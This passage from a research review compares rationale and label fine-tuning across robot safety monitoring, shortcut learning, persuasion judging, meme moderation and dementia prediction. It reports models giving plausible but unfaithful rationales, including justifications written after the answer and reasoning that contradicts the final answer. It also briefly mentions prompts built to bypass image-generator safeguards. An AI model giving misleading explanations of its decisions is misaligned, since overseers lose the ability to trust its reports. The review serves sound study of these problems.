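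This design lets people check the two stages separately. If the system labels a segment "poor", a therapist can see whether it misread the child's gaze or gave gaze more weight than she would. The second model never receives the video, so unlike a model trained on rationales in the usual way, it has to base its label on the written descriptions. That doesn't show which descriptions affected the label, and the model could still use a shortcut in the text, such as a phrase that parents tend to say in a certain kind of exercise.

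However, anything the descriptions leave out is lost. The third therapist paid attention to whether the child was emotionally in tune with the parent, which is hard to put in a sentence about gaze or action. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 papers on multimodal systems that interpret human behaviour and found that most of these systems convert sight and sound into text before reasoning about them, which removes subtle social cues.

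Nguyen and Chew (2026), in *Social-Qwen*, tried a similar division with fine-tuning. Their system uses ten-second clips of lessons to judge how engaged a group of students is. A small model first describes each student, including their gaze, movements and emotions, and a second labels the group's engagement as low, medium or high. The group labels combined an expert's judgment with the students' own reports. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the descriptions used for training. The second model also receives the video, unlike Shi and Choo's, so it can label the group without relying on the descriptions.

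On held-out clips from the same dataset, the two-step versions scored 98.9–99.6%, and a model fine-tuned on the group labels alone scored 96.8%. Nguyen and Chew then tested both kinds of model on 318 expert-labelled clips of a film discussion, a debate and a quiz game, using labels from three experts. On these clips, the two-step versions scored 69.0–72.5%, the label-only model 67.8%, and the original small model 68.1%.

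Even the small advantage over the label-only model is doubtful. On the film discussion, the version that used every type of description scored 82.4%, but its other scores show that it gave the same answer for every clip. The label-only model did better on macro-F1, which weights the three levels of engagement equally and so penalises giving one answer throughout. It scored 0.38 overall, against 0.28–0.36 for the two-step versions. Describing individuals first improved results in the classroom, but there is little evidence that it taught the model to judge engagement in other settings.

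Experts use some information that is not in the video. In a follow-up study, *More Than 1v1*, Shi and Choo (2026) showed three speech therapists the system's analyses of home videos from five families. The therapists found the separate descriptions of gaze, action and vocal sounds familiar, but they didn't regard the system's labels as clinical judgments, because it had no information about the child's history or development over time. They also worried that a label such as "poor" could hurt parents or be misunderstood if no professional explained it. If therapists who know a child label the videos, their labels may partly reflect that knowledge, and a model fine-tuned on those labels would have the same problem as the skin-lesion classifier.

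## Robots near people: danger labels, scene cues and safety

A robot that moves among people has to judge how close they are and whether it is about to hit them. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) asked three small multimodal models to rate this danger in images from the robot's camera. On average across prompts, even the best model missed more than half of the most dangerous scenes, and fine-tuning on danger labels barely helped.

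### Rating danger from a robot's camera

The 1,243 images (713 indoor and 530 outdoor) come from a mobile robot's recordings. The four danger levels follow the distance zones in Edward T. Hall's work on personal space. "High" (18% of the images) means a person is so close that a collision or discomfort is unavoidable unless the robot acts at once. "Moderate" (33%) means the robot should adjust its path, "low" (24%) that it should keep watching, and "minimum" (25%) that there is no risk. Annotators chose the levels by eye, without measured distances, and Rudas and Kuzmenko acknowledge that this could cause errors. They don't say who the annotators were, so the labels can't be treated as expert labels.

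The study used three prompts: a brief one, one with more instructions, and one that led the model through a chain of reasoning about visual cues. Each asked for a danger level, a distance estimate and a box around the person. The two rounds of fine-tuning used 200 images, 50 from each danger level, and QLoRA, a form of LoRA for models stored at reduced numerical precision. The first round adapted only part of the attention layers, and the second adapted most of the model. The table shows averages over the three prompts and has no second-round result for InternVL.

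| Model | Accuracy before | After round 1 | After round 2 | High danger missed before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.0% | 25.4% | 27.6% | 60.5% | 56.8% | 56.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 30.4% | 30.0% | – | 97.4% | 96.7% | – |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28.8% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 98.4% | 93.1% | 94.5% |

Always answering "moderate" would be right on about a third of the images, a higher accuracy than any of these. Rudas and Kuzmenko compare misses before and after fine-tuning only for the highest level.

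The prompt mattered more than the fine-tuning. Averaged over models and rounds, the reasoning prompt found 32% of the high-danger scenes and the brief prompt only 12%, though the brief prompt had the better overall score. Qwen with the reasoning prompt and one round of fine-tuning found 79%, but its precision was very low, so many of the scenes it rated "high" were not high-danger. A program that answered "high" at random for 79% of images would find just as many, so the figure alone doesn't show that the model recognised danger.

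The study can only partly separate judging distance from reading other cues. The training set had equal numbers of images from each danger level, so fine-tuning did not reward favouring one label. The training and test images also came from different videos, so memorising a room would not have helped. But lighting and setting could still correlate with the danger level, for instance if people tend to be closer to the robot in corridors than outdoors. Rudas and Kuzmenko recorded both but didn't report results by either, and they didn't score the models' distance estimates. In any case, fine-tuning changed the results so little that there is hardly any gain to attribute to a shortcut.

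Qwen's boxes overlapped the person's true position by 0.49 on average in the high-danger scenes it recognised, and by 0.46 in those it missed. Rudas and Kuzmenko infer that the models generally ignore where people are when they rate danger. A narrower reading is that Qwen usually found the person about equally well in both cases, but misjudged what that position meant.

### Crossing the instruction with the cue

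A better design would show people at the same distance in different settings, and at different distances in the same setting. Robot researchers already do something similar with instructions. Gerigk and colleagues, whose camera-angle experiment came up earlier, train a robot on task A with cue A and task B with cue B. They then test it on the crossed pairs, task A with cue B and task B with cue A, and calculate

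shortcut rate = crossed trials in which the robot attempts the cue's task / all crossed trials.

In one test, a real robot had to put a cup on the left or right target as instructed. In the 200 demonstrations, the purple cup always went left with a blue towel in the background, and the green cup always went right without the towel. A model called SmolVLA-V1 then succeeded in every trial with these familiar pairings, so an ordinary test would have given it a perfect score. In crossed trials, where the cues conflicted with the instruction, it followed the cues every time. The closely related SmolVLA followed them in 27.5% of crossed trials. When cup colour was the only cue, the rates were 17.5% for SmolVLA-V1 and 0% for SmolVLA. These figures come from one training run per condition and 40 crossed trials each.

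In simulation, with a large difference in camera angle, the shortcut rate was 99–100% for three models, including Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. It was 0% for SmolVLA, but SmolVLA completed the instructed task in only 10% of crossed trials and did neither task in the rest. A low shortcut rate is therefore reassuring only if the success rate is also high.

Gerigk and colleagues also propose a remedy called task scrubbing. A small classifier is trained to predict the task from the model's image features, while the training alters those features to make the prediction harder. The instruction then becomes a more reliable cue to the task than the image features. In the simulated test, this cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success in crossed trials from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on familiar pairings. It worked less well for π0.5. One of three training runs kept a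 shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success on familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

Gerigk and colleagues used results on crossed trials to choose how strongly to scrub, and they list tuning without such trials as an open problem. A developer who doesn't know which cue to cross couldn't tune this way. All their experiments involved only two tasks at a time.

### How datasets create these pairings

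Such pairings can arise without anyone planning them. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many datasets, in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. Each of the 27 datasets they analysed has little variety, and the datasets look so different from one another that the scene is nearly enough to identify which one a recording came from. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three models trained on the collection instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in a different dataset.

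For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the link between task and viewpoint as

normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and the viewpoints within each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. The viewpoint still gives away the dataset, but the model now needs the instruction to choose among four tasks.

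This assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each dataset. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, one model's success on crossed task-viewpoint pairs dropped to zero. The added viewpoints made the shortcut worse because each was tied to a particular task.

But developers may not need to film every combination. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with demonstrations of two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. The model succeeded in 20% of trials that swapped the viewpoints. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75% and lowered the shortcut score, which people assessed, from 0.6 to 0. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint helped less, with 55% success and a score of 0.15.

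Another approach is to supervise a model's attention as well as its actions. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that pushes attention toward the robot and the objects it needs. On a simulated coffee-making task with irrelevant objects on the table, π0.5's success rate rose from 58% to 85%. Across eight tasks with such objects, the average overlap between its attention and regions marked by a person rose from 0.16 to 0.92. The increase in overlap is weaker evidence, because the loss trains attention directly. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image instead, π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%.

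### Recognising and anticipating collisions

When a model's job is to prevent collisions, following the wrong cue can get someone hurt. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests three existing models as safety monitors, without fine-tuning them. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, has 2,940 simulated episodes of a robot and a person sharing an indoor space. The labels come from the simulator's contact records, so no annotator had to judge what happened.

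The models were given three moments from each clip. In one task, they classified the robot as safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, they predicted whether either kind of collision was about to happen. Each task had 450 clips, evenly divided among the three answers. One human expert answered the same questions, with views from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head for some clips, and two additional outside views for others. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100, and the share of near misses in which the monitor wrongly predicted a collision.

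| Monitor | Current state, first-person views | Current state, all views | Warning, first-person views | Warning, all views | False alarms on near misses, all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 56.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 58.3 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

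Depth images raised the best warning score to only 51.2. Averaged over models and input types, the models correctly identified 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with furniture or walls. For imminent collisions, the figures were 57% and 34%. About half of the errors on imminent collisions with furniture or walls were warnings about the person instead, so not every wrong answer would leave the robot moving.

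The near misses work somewhat like crossed trials, because the person is close but no collision follows. The high false-alarm rates of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that they often treat closeness itself as danger. But some of these clips are hard for people too, since the expert raised false alarms on 47% of the near misses when given only first-person views.

The human comparison has other limits. The expert saw each clip once and completed the two viewing conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the improvement with all views. The expert was poor at spotting contact with furniture from the first-person views, where light contact may leave no visible trace. A real monitor would watch continuously and affect what the robot does next, whereas these clips are short and fixed.

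Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot among walking people, with distances measured by motion capture. The recordings contained no collisions, so the model had to distinguish safe moments from ones where the robot came within a metre of someone. It scored 52% on the current state, which is about chance. Its answers agreed with its own stated distances and trends in 49 of 50 clips, but the correlation between those distances and the measured ones was only 0.24. Someone reading its explanation would have found a sensible argument based on a wrong distance. Wang and colleagues could detect this error because they had measured distances, which the danger-rating study lacked.

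Newer models may do better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the successor to the robotics model in the table improved significantly on tests of human proximity and of following safety instructions.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

In the danger-rating images, a model that missed every high-danger scene but rated all the others correctly would score 82%. Accuracy can also mislead a developer choosing between viewpoints in TouchSafeBench. Of the three viewpoint tests, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had its best warning accuracy, 46.4%, when it received only an overhead map, and it raised false alarms on just 6% of near misses. But its F1 score for imminent collisions with furniture and walls was 8.5 with the map, compared with 36.8 from the first-person views.

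Accuracy counts a needless stop and an injury as one error each. If p is the probability of a collision, a robot should stop when

p × harm of a collision > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop.

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. This rule depends on trustworthy probabilities, but the fine-tuned video models described earlier were badly overconfident.

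Stopping too easily is also a problem. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous moments but also raises an alarm in 5% of safe ones. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and people might start to ignore them or turn the monitor off. Evaluations therefore need to report misses and false alarms separately, calculated for the rate at which danger actually occurs.

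Shortcuts make average accuracy even less informative because they concentrate errors in unusual situations. If 1% of a robot's instructions call for a different task from the one paired with the scene in training, a robot that always chooses its task from the scene could still be right 99% of the time.

### Training a robot model to reason about safety

One possible remedy is to train the model to write out its safety reasoning before it answers. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tried this at Google DeepMind with part of their ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. A model receives a generated picture and a rule, such as a 20 kg lifting limit, and must point to the objects it may handle. Human raters marked the objects that break the rule, and pointing to any of them counts as a violation. On 164 pairs of rules and images, existing models had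 violation rates of 38.6% to 75%.

Jindal and colleagues then trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 200 more pairs. The target reasoning followed a template in which the model lists every object, marks each as satisfying or breaking the rule, then points to the acceptable ones. After this supervised fine-tuning, they used reward-based training with a penalty for violations. The resulting model violated the rules less often than every major model they compared it with, even when those models also reasoned before answering. Its reasoning was half as long as before, and its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

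It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reasoning. Jindal and colleagues did not train a version on the same 200 pairs without the reasoning, and the penalty would discourage violations with or without it. The measure also favours caution, since a model that pointed to nothing would never break a rule. With 164 test pairs, a violation rate near one third has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a narrow lead over another model would be weak evidence of a real difference.

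Some of the gain may simply have come from the model learning what the question was asking, as the paper's own example suggests. The rule forbids touching anything hot from friction, and the picture shows a smoking rope. The untrained model correctly identified the hot section but misread the request as asking for objects that break the rule, so it pointed to the rope. Some audio models gained in a similar way, by learning the required answer format.

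We can also learn little from the experiment about a robot in motion. The model had a still picture and no deadline, while a robot near people has to decide before they move. In a separate test on videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk about a metre. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real use. It tests models as live safety guards on 1,200 scenarios seen from a robot's viewpoint and annotated at half-second steps. The models missed certain hazards and could be misled by visual cues. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced a test of whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

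Estimating the rate of rare violations takes far more data, because a model with no violations in 164 tests could still have a true violation rate of up to about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The training and test pictures also came from the same generation process, so good test results may not carry over to homes and factories.

Jindal and colleagues also did not test whether the written reasons are faithful. In the rope example, the trained model's reasoning lists five objects as acceptable, with a point for each, but its final answer includes only one. That answer is safe, but a supervisor reading the reasoning would expect the robot to treat all five as acceptable.

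## Judging persuasive images: what training on written rationales adds

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* compares training with and without written rationales, which Jindal and colleagues' robot experiment did not do. The models had to judge whether an image persuasively conveys a message. Models fine-tuned on rationales were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on labels alone, and they could also explain their answers. Their explanations usually fitted both the image and the answer, and did so almost as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

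### The case for training on reasons

Rationale fine-tuning trains a model on targets such as "the doctor looks overwhelmed, which may discourage viewers". To do well in training, the model has to recognize the doctor's expression and describe it before giving its answer. A user can then look at the picture to check whether the doctor looks overwhelmed, which they couldn't do if the model had only answered "unpersuasive" and never mentioned the doctor.

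Rationales from a stronger model can also teach the student model a way of weighing evidence that it lacks. The study found that models often treated any object related to the message as proof that the image was persuasive. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model labeled an image persuasive because it showed a kitchen with a coffee machine, although the annotators had found it unpersuasive. In reward-based training, a model learns only from its own attempts, so if they all use this shortcut, there is no better reasoning to reward.

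### Votes from annotators, reasons from larger models

The main experiments used a dataset that pairs 14,161 AI-generated images with 596 messages. Four annotators, who were not experts, rated each pair from 0 to 10. Because some annotators gave much higher ratings than others, the researchers compared each rating with the same person's other ratings. A rating in that person's top quarter counted as a vote for "persuasive", one in the bottom quarter counted as a vote for "unpersuasive", and the rest did not count. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least 75% of the votes agreed.

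The final set had about 1,029 pairs, or 7% of the original. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15 for the original ratings and 0.50 for the votes on the remaining pairs. The experiment therefore covers fairly clear cases of a question on which people often disagree. No message appears in both the training and test sets, so memorising each message's usual label would not help on the test.

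The four student models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Phi-3.5-Vision, Gemma-3-4B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. A larger "teacher" model from the same family wrote the rationales for each student. The teacher received the image, the message and the correct label, and answered seven prompts about why the label was right. Some prompts were about the whole scene and others about particular objects, and some also required evidence against the label. Each teacher produced about 5,700 usable rationales. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, each with its own split of the data.

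### Accuracy with and without reasons

The table gives balanced accuracy, so always answering "persuasive" would score 50%. "Reasons first" means the researchers asked for a rationale before the answer. Both reward methods used GRPO and rewarded correct answers, but one updated the model only on the words of the answer, and the other on the rationale too.

| Training and request | Qwen | Phi | Gemma | LLaVA |
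|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answer only | 63.2% | 65.2% | 61.7% | 50.6% |
| None, reasons first | 61.9% | 56.9% | 55.2% | 52.0% |
| Labels, answer only | 74.6% | 73.7% | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Labels, reasons first | 69.1% | 64.3% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| Rewards on answer, reasons first | 70.8% | 67.5% | 71.5% | 53.2% |
| Rewards on both, reasons first | 69.2% | 55.3% | 66.7% | 56.1% |
| Rationales and labels, reasons first | 75.1% | 74.8% | 75.7% | 72.5% |

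Rationale fine-tuning scored 0.5 to 3.6 points above ordinary label-only fine-tuning on three students and 0.4 points below it on LLaVA. Only the gains for Phi and Gemma were statistically significant, and only narrowly. Keeping accuracy level may also require many rationales per image. In a separate experiment with 1,520 rationales instead of about 5,700, Phi scored 70.9% and LLaVA 68.6%, both below label-only training. (The length of training differed too, so this comparison is rough.)

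When the researchers asked the label-only models for rationales, balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 points for Qwen, 9.4 for Phi, 6.4 for Gemma and 7.1 for LLaVA. LLaVA left out the rationale in 86.4% of cases and Qwen in 13.4%. Gemma's rationales supported its own answer only 81.2% of the time.

Label-only training probably didn't cause all of the drop. When asked for reasons first, the original Phi lost 8.3 points and the original Gemma lost 6.5, almost as much as their fine-tuned versions. The effect of fine-tuning is clearer for Qwen, which lost only 1.3 points before it was fine-tuned.

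LLaVA's drop in accuracy can't come mainly from bad rationales, because it rarely gave any. For them to explain the whole drop, LLaVA would have had to be right only about 21% of the time when it gave a rationale, assuming it kept its usual accuracy when it didn't. More likely, the unfamiliar request itself disrupted its answers. LLaVA may have lost the habit of giving rationales more than the ability to give them, like the medical model that stopped drawing boxes.

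Both reward methods did worse than label-only training on all four students. The original models called most images persuasive, and the researchers suggest that the rewards reinforced this, since "persuasive" is correct about half the time. The GRPO formula may be another reason. If every answer in a group is "persuasive", all the scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about persuasion from that image. The reward-trained models also had at most three passes through the data, while the others had up to ten.

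### Three measures of faithfulness

The researchers measured three properties of the rationales, none of which is enough to establish faithfulness.

Groundedness is the share of rationales whose main claims fit the image, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a check of 300 rationales, the model accepted 247, and people accepted 238 of those. The model also rejected 33 that people accepted, so the groundedness scores are probably somewhat too low.

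Consistency is the share of rationales that support the model's answer. GPT-5 reads only the rationale and infers which answer it supports.

Sensitivity tests whether the evidence in the rationale matters to the model's decision. GPT-5 turns the rationale into an editing instruction that weakens the cited evidence, and an image editor carries it out. For example, if a rationale cites a colourful anatomical figure on an exercise ball, the editor might replace the figure with an ordinary person. The researchers then calculate

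Δ = log p(answer | original image, message) − log p(answer | edited image, message).

If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.8 to 0.6, Δ is about 0.29. Any positive value counts as sensitive. This tests the effect of the visual evidence named in the rationale, but not the effect of the rationale itself.

The table shows averages over the four students. The reward-trained version is the one that updated only on answers.

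| Training | Groundedness | Consistency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 90.3% | 75.1% |
| Rewards on answer | 67.6% | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| Rationales and labels | 79.3% | 99.1% | 65.7% |

Average groundedness stayed between 60% and 80%, so the judge still rejected about one in five rationales from models fine-tuned on rationales. Rationale fine-tuning's lead over reward-based training came entirely from Gemma and LLaVA. The two methods tied on Phi, and the reward-trained version of Qwen led 86.8% to 81.9%. Sampled rationales from the teachers scored only 80–86%, which probably limited what students could learn by imitating them.

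The near-perfect consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the teachers' rationales often reveal the label early. Some begin with phrases such as "The image fails to be persuasive because". In two of the seven prompt formats, the first heading is "Positive" for a persuasive image and "Negative" for an unpersuasive one, so a student that has learned either format reveals its answer in its first word. It still writes its reasons before the final label, but it may have chosen its answer before writing them, which weakens part of the case for rationale training.

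The original models scored higher on sensitivity than the rationale-trained models, both on average and for three of the four students. The researchers suggest that teachers list minor details alongside important ones, so students learn to cite evidence that matters less. But some of the difference may come from how the models react to any edit. When the researchers made visible edits that should not have affected persuasiveness, the original models scored 54.4% and the rationale-trained models 46.7%. Subtracting these figures from the sensitivity scores leaves 20.7 points for the original models and 19.0 for the rationale-trained ones, so rationale training did not improve sensitivity but may have reduced it only slightly.

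### Good rationales for wrong answers

The researchers counted a rationale as valid if it was both grounded and consistent. Checking for validity would give a user almost no help in deciding whether to trust an answer. Averaged over the four rationale-trained students, 79% of the rationales for correct answers were valid, as were 77% of those for wrong answers. An answer with a valid rationale was therefore right about 74.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for all answers.

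This is partly due to the task, because most images contain something that helps the message and something that hurts it, so a model can support either answer with a true observation. A user can still catch false claims about the image, or decide that the model gave a detail too much weight.

Readers also can't tell from a valid rationale that a case is a close call. The researchers tested Qwen and Gemma on 246 pairs that had split the annotators two against two. After rationale training, groundedness and consistency were about as high as on the clear cases, but sensitivity fell to about 51%. This test used only one training seed.

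Rationale training changed the models' written arguments. GPT-6 Astra classified rationales for "persuasive" answers by whether they relied only on the presence of something related to the message. The share that did fell from 65% to 26% for Phi, from 20% to 13% for Qwen and from 14% to 11% for LLaVA, but rose from 2% to 4% for Gemma. These figures describe only the written arguments, and the models could still use the shortcut without mentioning it. Label-only training also corrected most of the models' tendency to answer "persuasive" too often, even though it included no rationales. A more direct test would be to add a related object, such as a coffee machine, to an unpersuasive image and see whether the answer changed.

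### Reasons written with the answer in view

A teacher model that is given the correct label can usually argue for it, even if it would have chosen the other label on its own. In that case, its rationale may be a justification after the fact, and the student model learns to write similar justifications.

To examine this, the researchers also had the teachers choose a label themselves and explain it. These explanations were similar to the ones the teachers wrote when they were given the label, averaging 91.6% on a measure of similarity in meaning. But the comparison leaves out cases where the teacher chose the wrong label, which is where the worry is greatest.

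The 91.6% figure is also hard to interpret because two texts defending the same verdict on the same image will usually be similar. A second measure gave 91.8%, which fell to 51.4% after a rescaling that normally puts unrelated sentences near zero. Comparing rationales for opposite labels would have given a more useful baseline.

The researchers also edited the evidence the teachers had cited. This lowered the teachers' confidence in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% for irrelevant edits, so the cited evidence often did affect their judgments. But this test, too, covered only images the teachers had judged correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that the rationales were after-the-fact justifications.

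Correcting the teachers' mistakes did not reliably make the students more accurate. After GPT-5 revised the faulty rationales in the experiment with 1,520 rationales, Phi and Gemma improved by less than a point, while Qwen and LLaVA lost more than a point. One revised rationale, for the message "Clean your home's windows", added a mention of the dirty windows and cleaning supplies in the picture, which made the description more accurate but also added evidence for the opposite label.

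Another problem with training on explanations of correct labels is that, in use, a model has to explain its own predictions, some of which are wrong. Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in text-only models in *Reason2Decide*. Their main dataset came from a Canadian telephone health service, where nurses recorded one of 12 recommendations, ranging from home care to going to the emergency department immediately. The nurses' recommendations are expert labels, but in the main experiment a language model that had seen them wrote the rationales.

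Hasan and colleagues' model predicts a recommendation and then explains it. During training, they gradually replaced the nurse's label in the explanation prompt with the model's own prediction, up to 90% of the time. Their mid-sized model reached a macro-F1 of 59.9, compared with 57.1 for label-only training and 57.3 for the same method without the replacement. But the target explanation always justified the nurse's label, even when the prompt contained a wrong prediction. The method therefore gives the model practice with its own mistakes but doesn't train it to report what led to them.

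### Lost explanations in other tasks

In other tasks, too, label-only training can stop models from explaining their answers. *TLRD* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks at language models that make predictions from table rows written out as text, such as loan applications. It says that after label-only fine-tuning, these models tend to give short answers and no longer reliably explain them, and it cites earlier work on protein models that calls this explanation collapse.

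Their remedy again uses a teacher that knows the correct label. The teacher also receives statistics for the whole dataset and a set of similar past cases, but the student gets only the row. In one example, the student correctly predicts that a borrower will default. It explains that certain details are identical across similar borrowers who defaulted, so it has learned to describe a comparison it could not make without other borrowers' records. Liang and colleagues warn that students may copy plausible but unsupported justifications from their teachers.

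*When Eyes Betray AI* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures lost explanations more directly, using a detector of AI-edited photographs. The researchers started with photographs of people looking at each other and used an image generator to repaint one person's eyes so that they looked away. The edit determined the label "fake", so no expert had to judge the photograph. They fine-tuned one version of the detector on the verdict alone and another on the verdict plus four sentences about gaze. The sentences came from templates that depended only on the label, so they contained no details of the particular photograph.

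The version trained with reasons mentioned gaze in 70.6% of its outputs. The verdict-only version never mentioned gaze and gave no explanation even when asked for one. The original detector had never mentioned gaze on these images either, so the fall in mentions of texture, from 71.2% of outputs before verdict-only training to 0.3% after, is better evidence that the training suppressed explanations.

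However, counting words does not show what a model uses. Both versions scored about 99.9% on photographs in which only the eye region had changed, so the verdict-only version must also have used something in that region. It may have used traces left by the repainting rather than gaze. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by repainting the eyes without changing the direction of gaze.

The version trained with reasons also mentioned gaze where it was irrelevant. In a test on other AI-generated pictures of people, it classified 113 fakes as real photographs, and in 94 of those cases it confidently cited natural-looking gaze.

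## Harmful content and disease prediction: when training on rationales makes models worse

In the persuasion experiment, models fine-tuned on rationales were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on labels alone. But they were much less accurate than label-only models at spotting memes that are harmful only because of how the picture and caption combine, and at predicting dementia from health records, a task that involves text but no images. For both tasks, language models that were given the correct label wrote the rationales, and people who checked a sample found them mostly sound.

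### Memes that are harmful only in combination

In *MuPHI*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of captioned pictures in which neither the picture nor the caption is harmful alone. A picture of someone eating with chopsticks is harmless with the caption "lunch break", but the caption "strange food tastes" makes it a jibe at East Asian food. The harmful pairs came from an existing set of prompts written to bypass image generators' safeguards. Two annotators reviewed every pair and flagged unclear ones for revision, so these are not expert labels.

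Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this dataset and, separately, on three existing collections: Facebook Hateful Memes (FHM), memes about COVID-19 (Harm-C) and political memes (Harm-P). They produced the rationales by telling three models to argue for the correct label and having a fourth merge the arguments. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 33 on a balanced test set.

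| Training | MuPHI | FHM | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 53.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| Labels | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Rationales and labels | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |

Training on rationales improved on the original model on every dataset, though only barely on Harm-C. It beat label-only training only on FHM, by 1.5 points.

The label-only row is less certain than the others. The paper's text gives 88.4, 78.0 and 74.5 for MuPHI, Harm-C and Harm-P. The table's figures for the three meme collections are probably the final ones, because they match averages over three training runs reported elsewhere in the paper. An earlier version had much higher label-only scores of 73.7 on FHM, 82.8 on Harm-C and 88.8 on Harm-P. The scores for rationale training are the same in both versions. With the earlier figures, rationale training did worse than label-only training on FHM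 too, by about 12 points.

The test prompt may explain the change. The revised paper describes a single prompt for all the datasets, which asks for reasoning before the verdict. In the persuasion experiment, the label-only models lost accuracy when asked for reasons first. Rationale training does worse on three or four of the datasets, depending on the version of the paper, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

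In one case, the rationale-trained model wrongly answered "benign" for a picture of a printer with two $100 bills coming out of it and the caption "look like a million bucks". It described the picture and caption correctly, which would be enough for a person to recognise counterfeiting. But the model inferred only that the user can print money, and took this as a message of "financial empowerment". Saha and colleagues argue that the model had learned a template for writing rationales without learning which inference should connect the evidence to the verdict.

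A single example can't establish that, but a comparison in the earlier version also suggests it. A GPT model compared both models' reasoning on 96 test items with annotator-corrected rationales. The rationale-trained model identified the right visual evidence in 95 items, versus 90 for the label-only model, but correctly explained why the meme was harmful or harmless in only 69, versus 74. Differences of five items could easily be due to chance.

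### Predicting dementia from health records

The evidence from dementia prediction is stronger, because the researchers trained many more models. In *Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) used health histories derived from UK Biobank, a large British research database. Each record lists a person's sex, past diagnoses, and some cognitive and lifestyle measures, with the person's age at each entry. The average record has only 17.7 of the 1,167 possible entries.

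The model must predict whether the person will be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The label is a diagnosis that appeared later in the person's records, so no expert inferred it from the history the model receives. Su and colleagues removed everything from the year before diagnosis for people who developed dementia, and matched the controls by sex and age.

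They compared three training targets: the label alone, a free-form rationale followed by the label, and a three-step rationale followed by the label. GPT-5.4 wrote the rationales after seeing the correct label. Combining the three targets with three training-set sizes, four learning rates, two base models and seven ways of generating the output gave 504 matched configurations. These provide less evidence than 504 independent experiments would, because they come from 72 combinations of training settings, each tested in seven ways on the same 853 people.

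The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen future patient than to a randomly chosen control, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC | Gain from ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.065 |
| Free rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.030 |
| Three-step rationale, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | 0.005 |

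The median label-only configuration scored 0.755, higher than the best configuration with rationales.

Part of the gap may arise because Su and colleagues measured risk as the probability of the label at the end of the output. After a rationale that argues for one answer, that probability may be close to 0 or 1 for most people, which would make the ranking coarse. But the rationale-trained model also made more mistakes in its yes-or-no answers. The best label-only configuration identified 91 of the 189 people in the test set who developed dementia and raised 26 false alarms among the 664 controls. The best configuration with free rationales identified 77 and raised 86 false alarms.

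A smaller check on cardiovascular disease gave less clear results. Label-only training had a higher ROC-AUC than rationale training (0.669 vs. 0.632), but it identified only 2.9% of future patients, compared with 12.3% after rationale training. Each method was run only once.

### Accurate rationales that don't separate patients from controls
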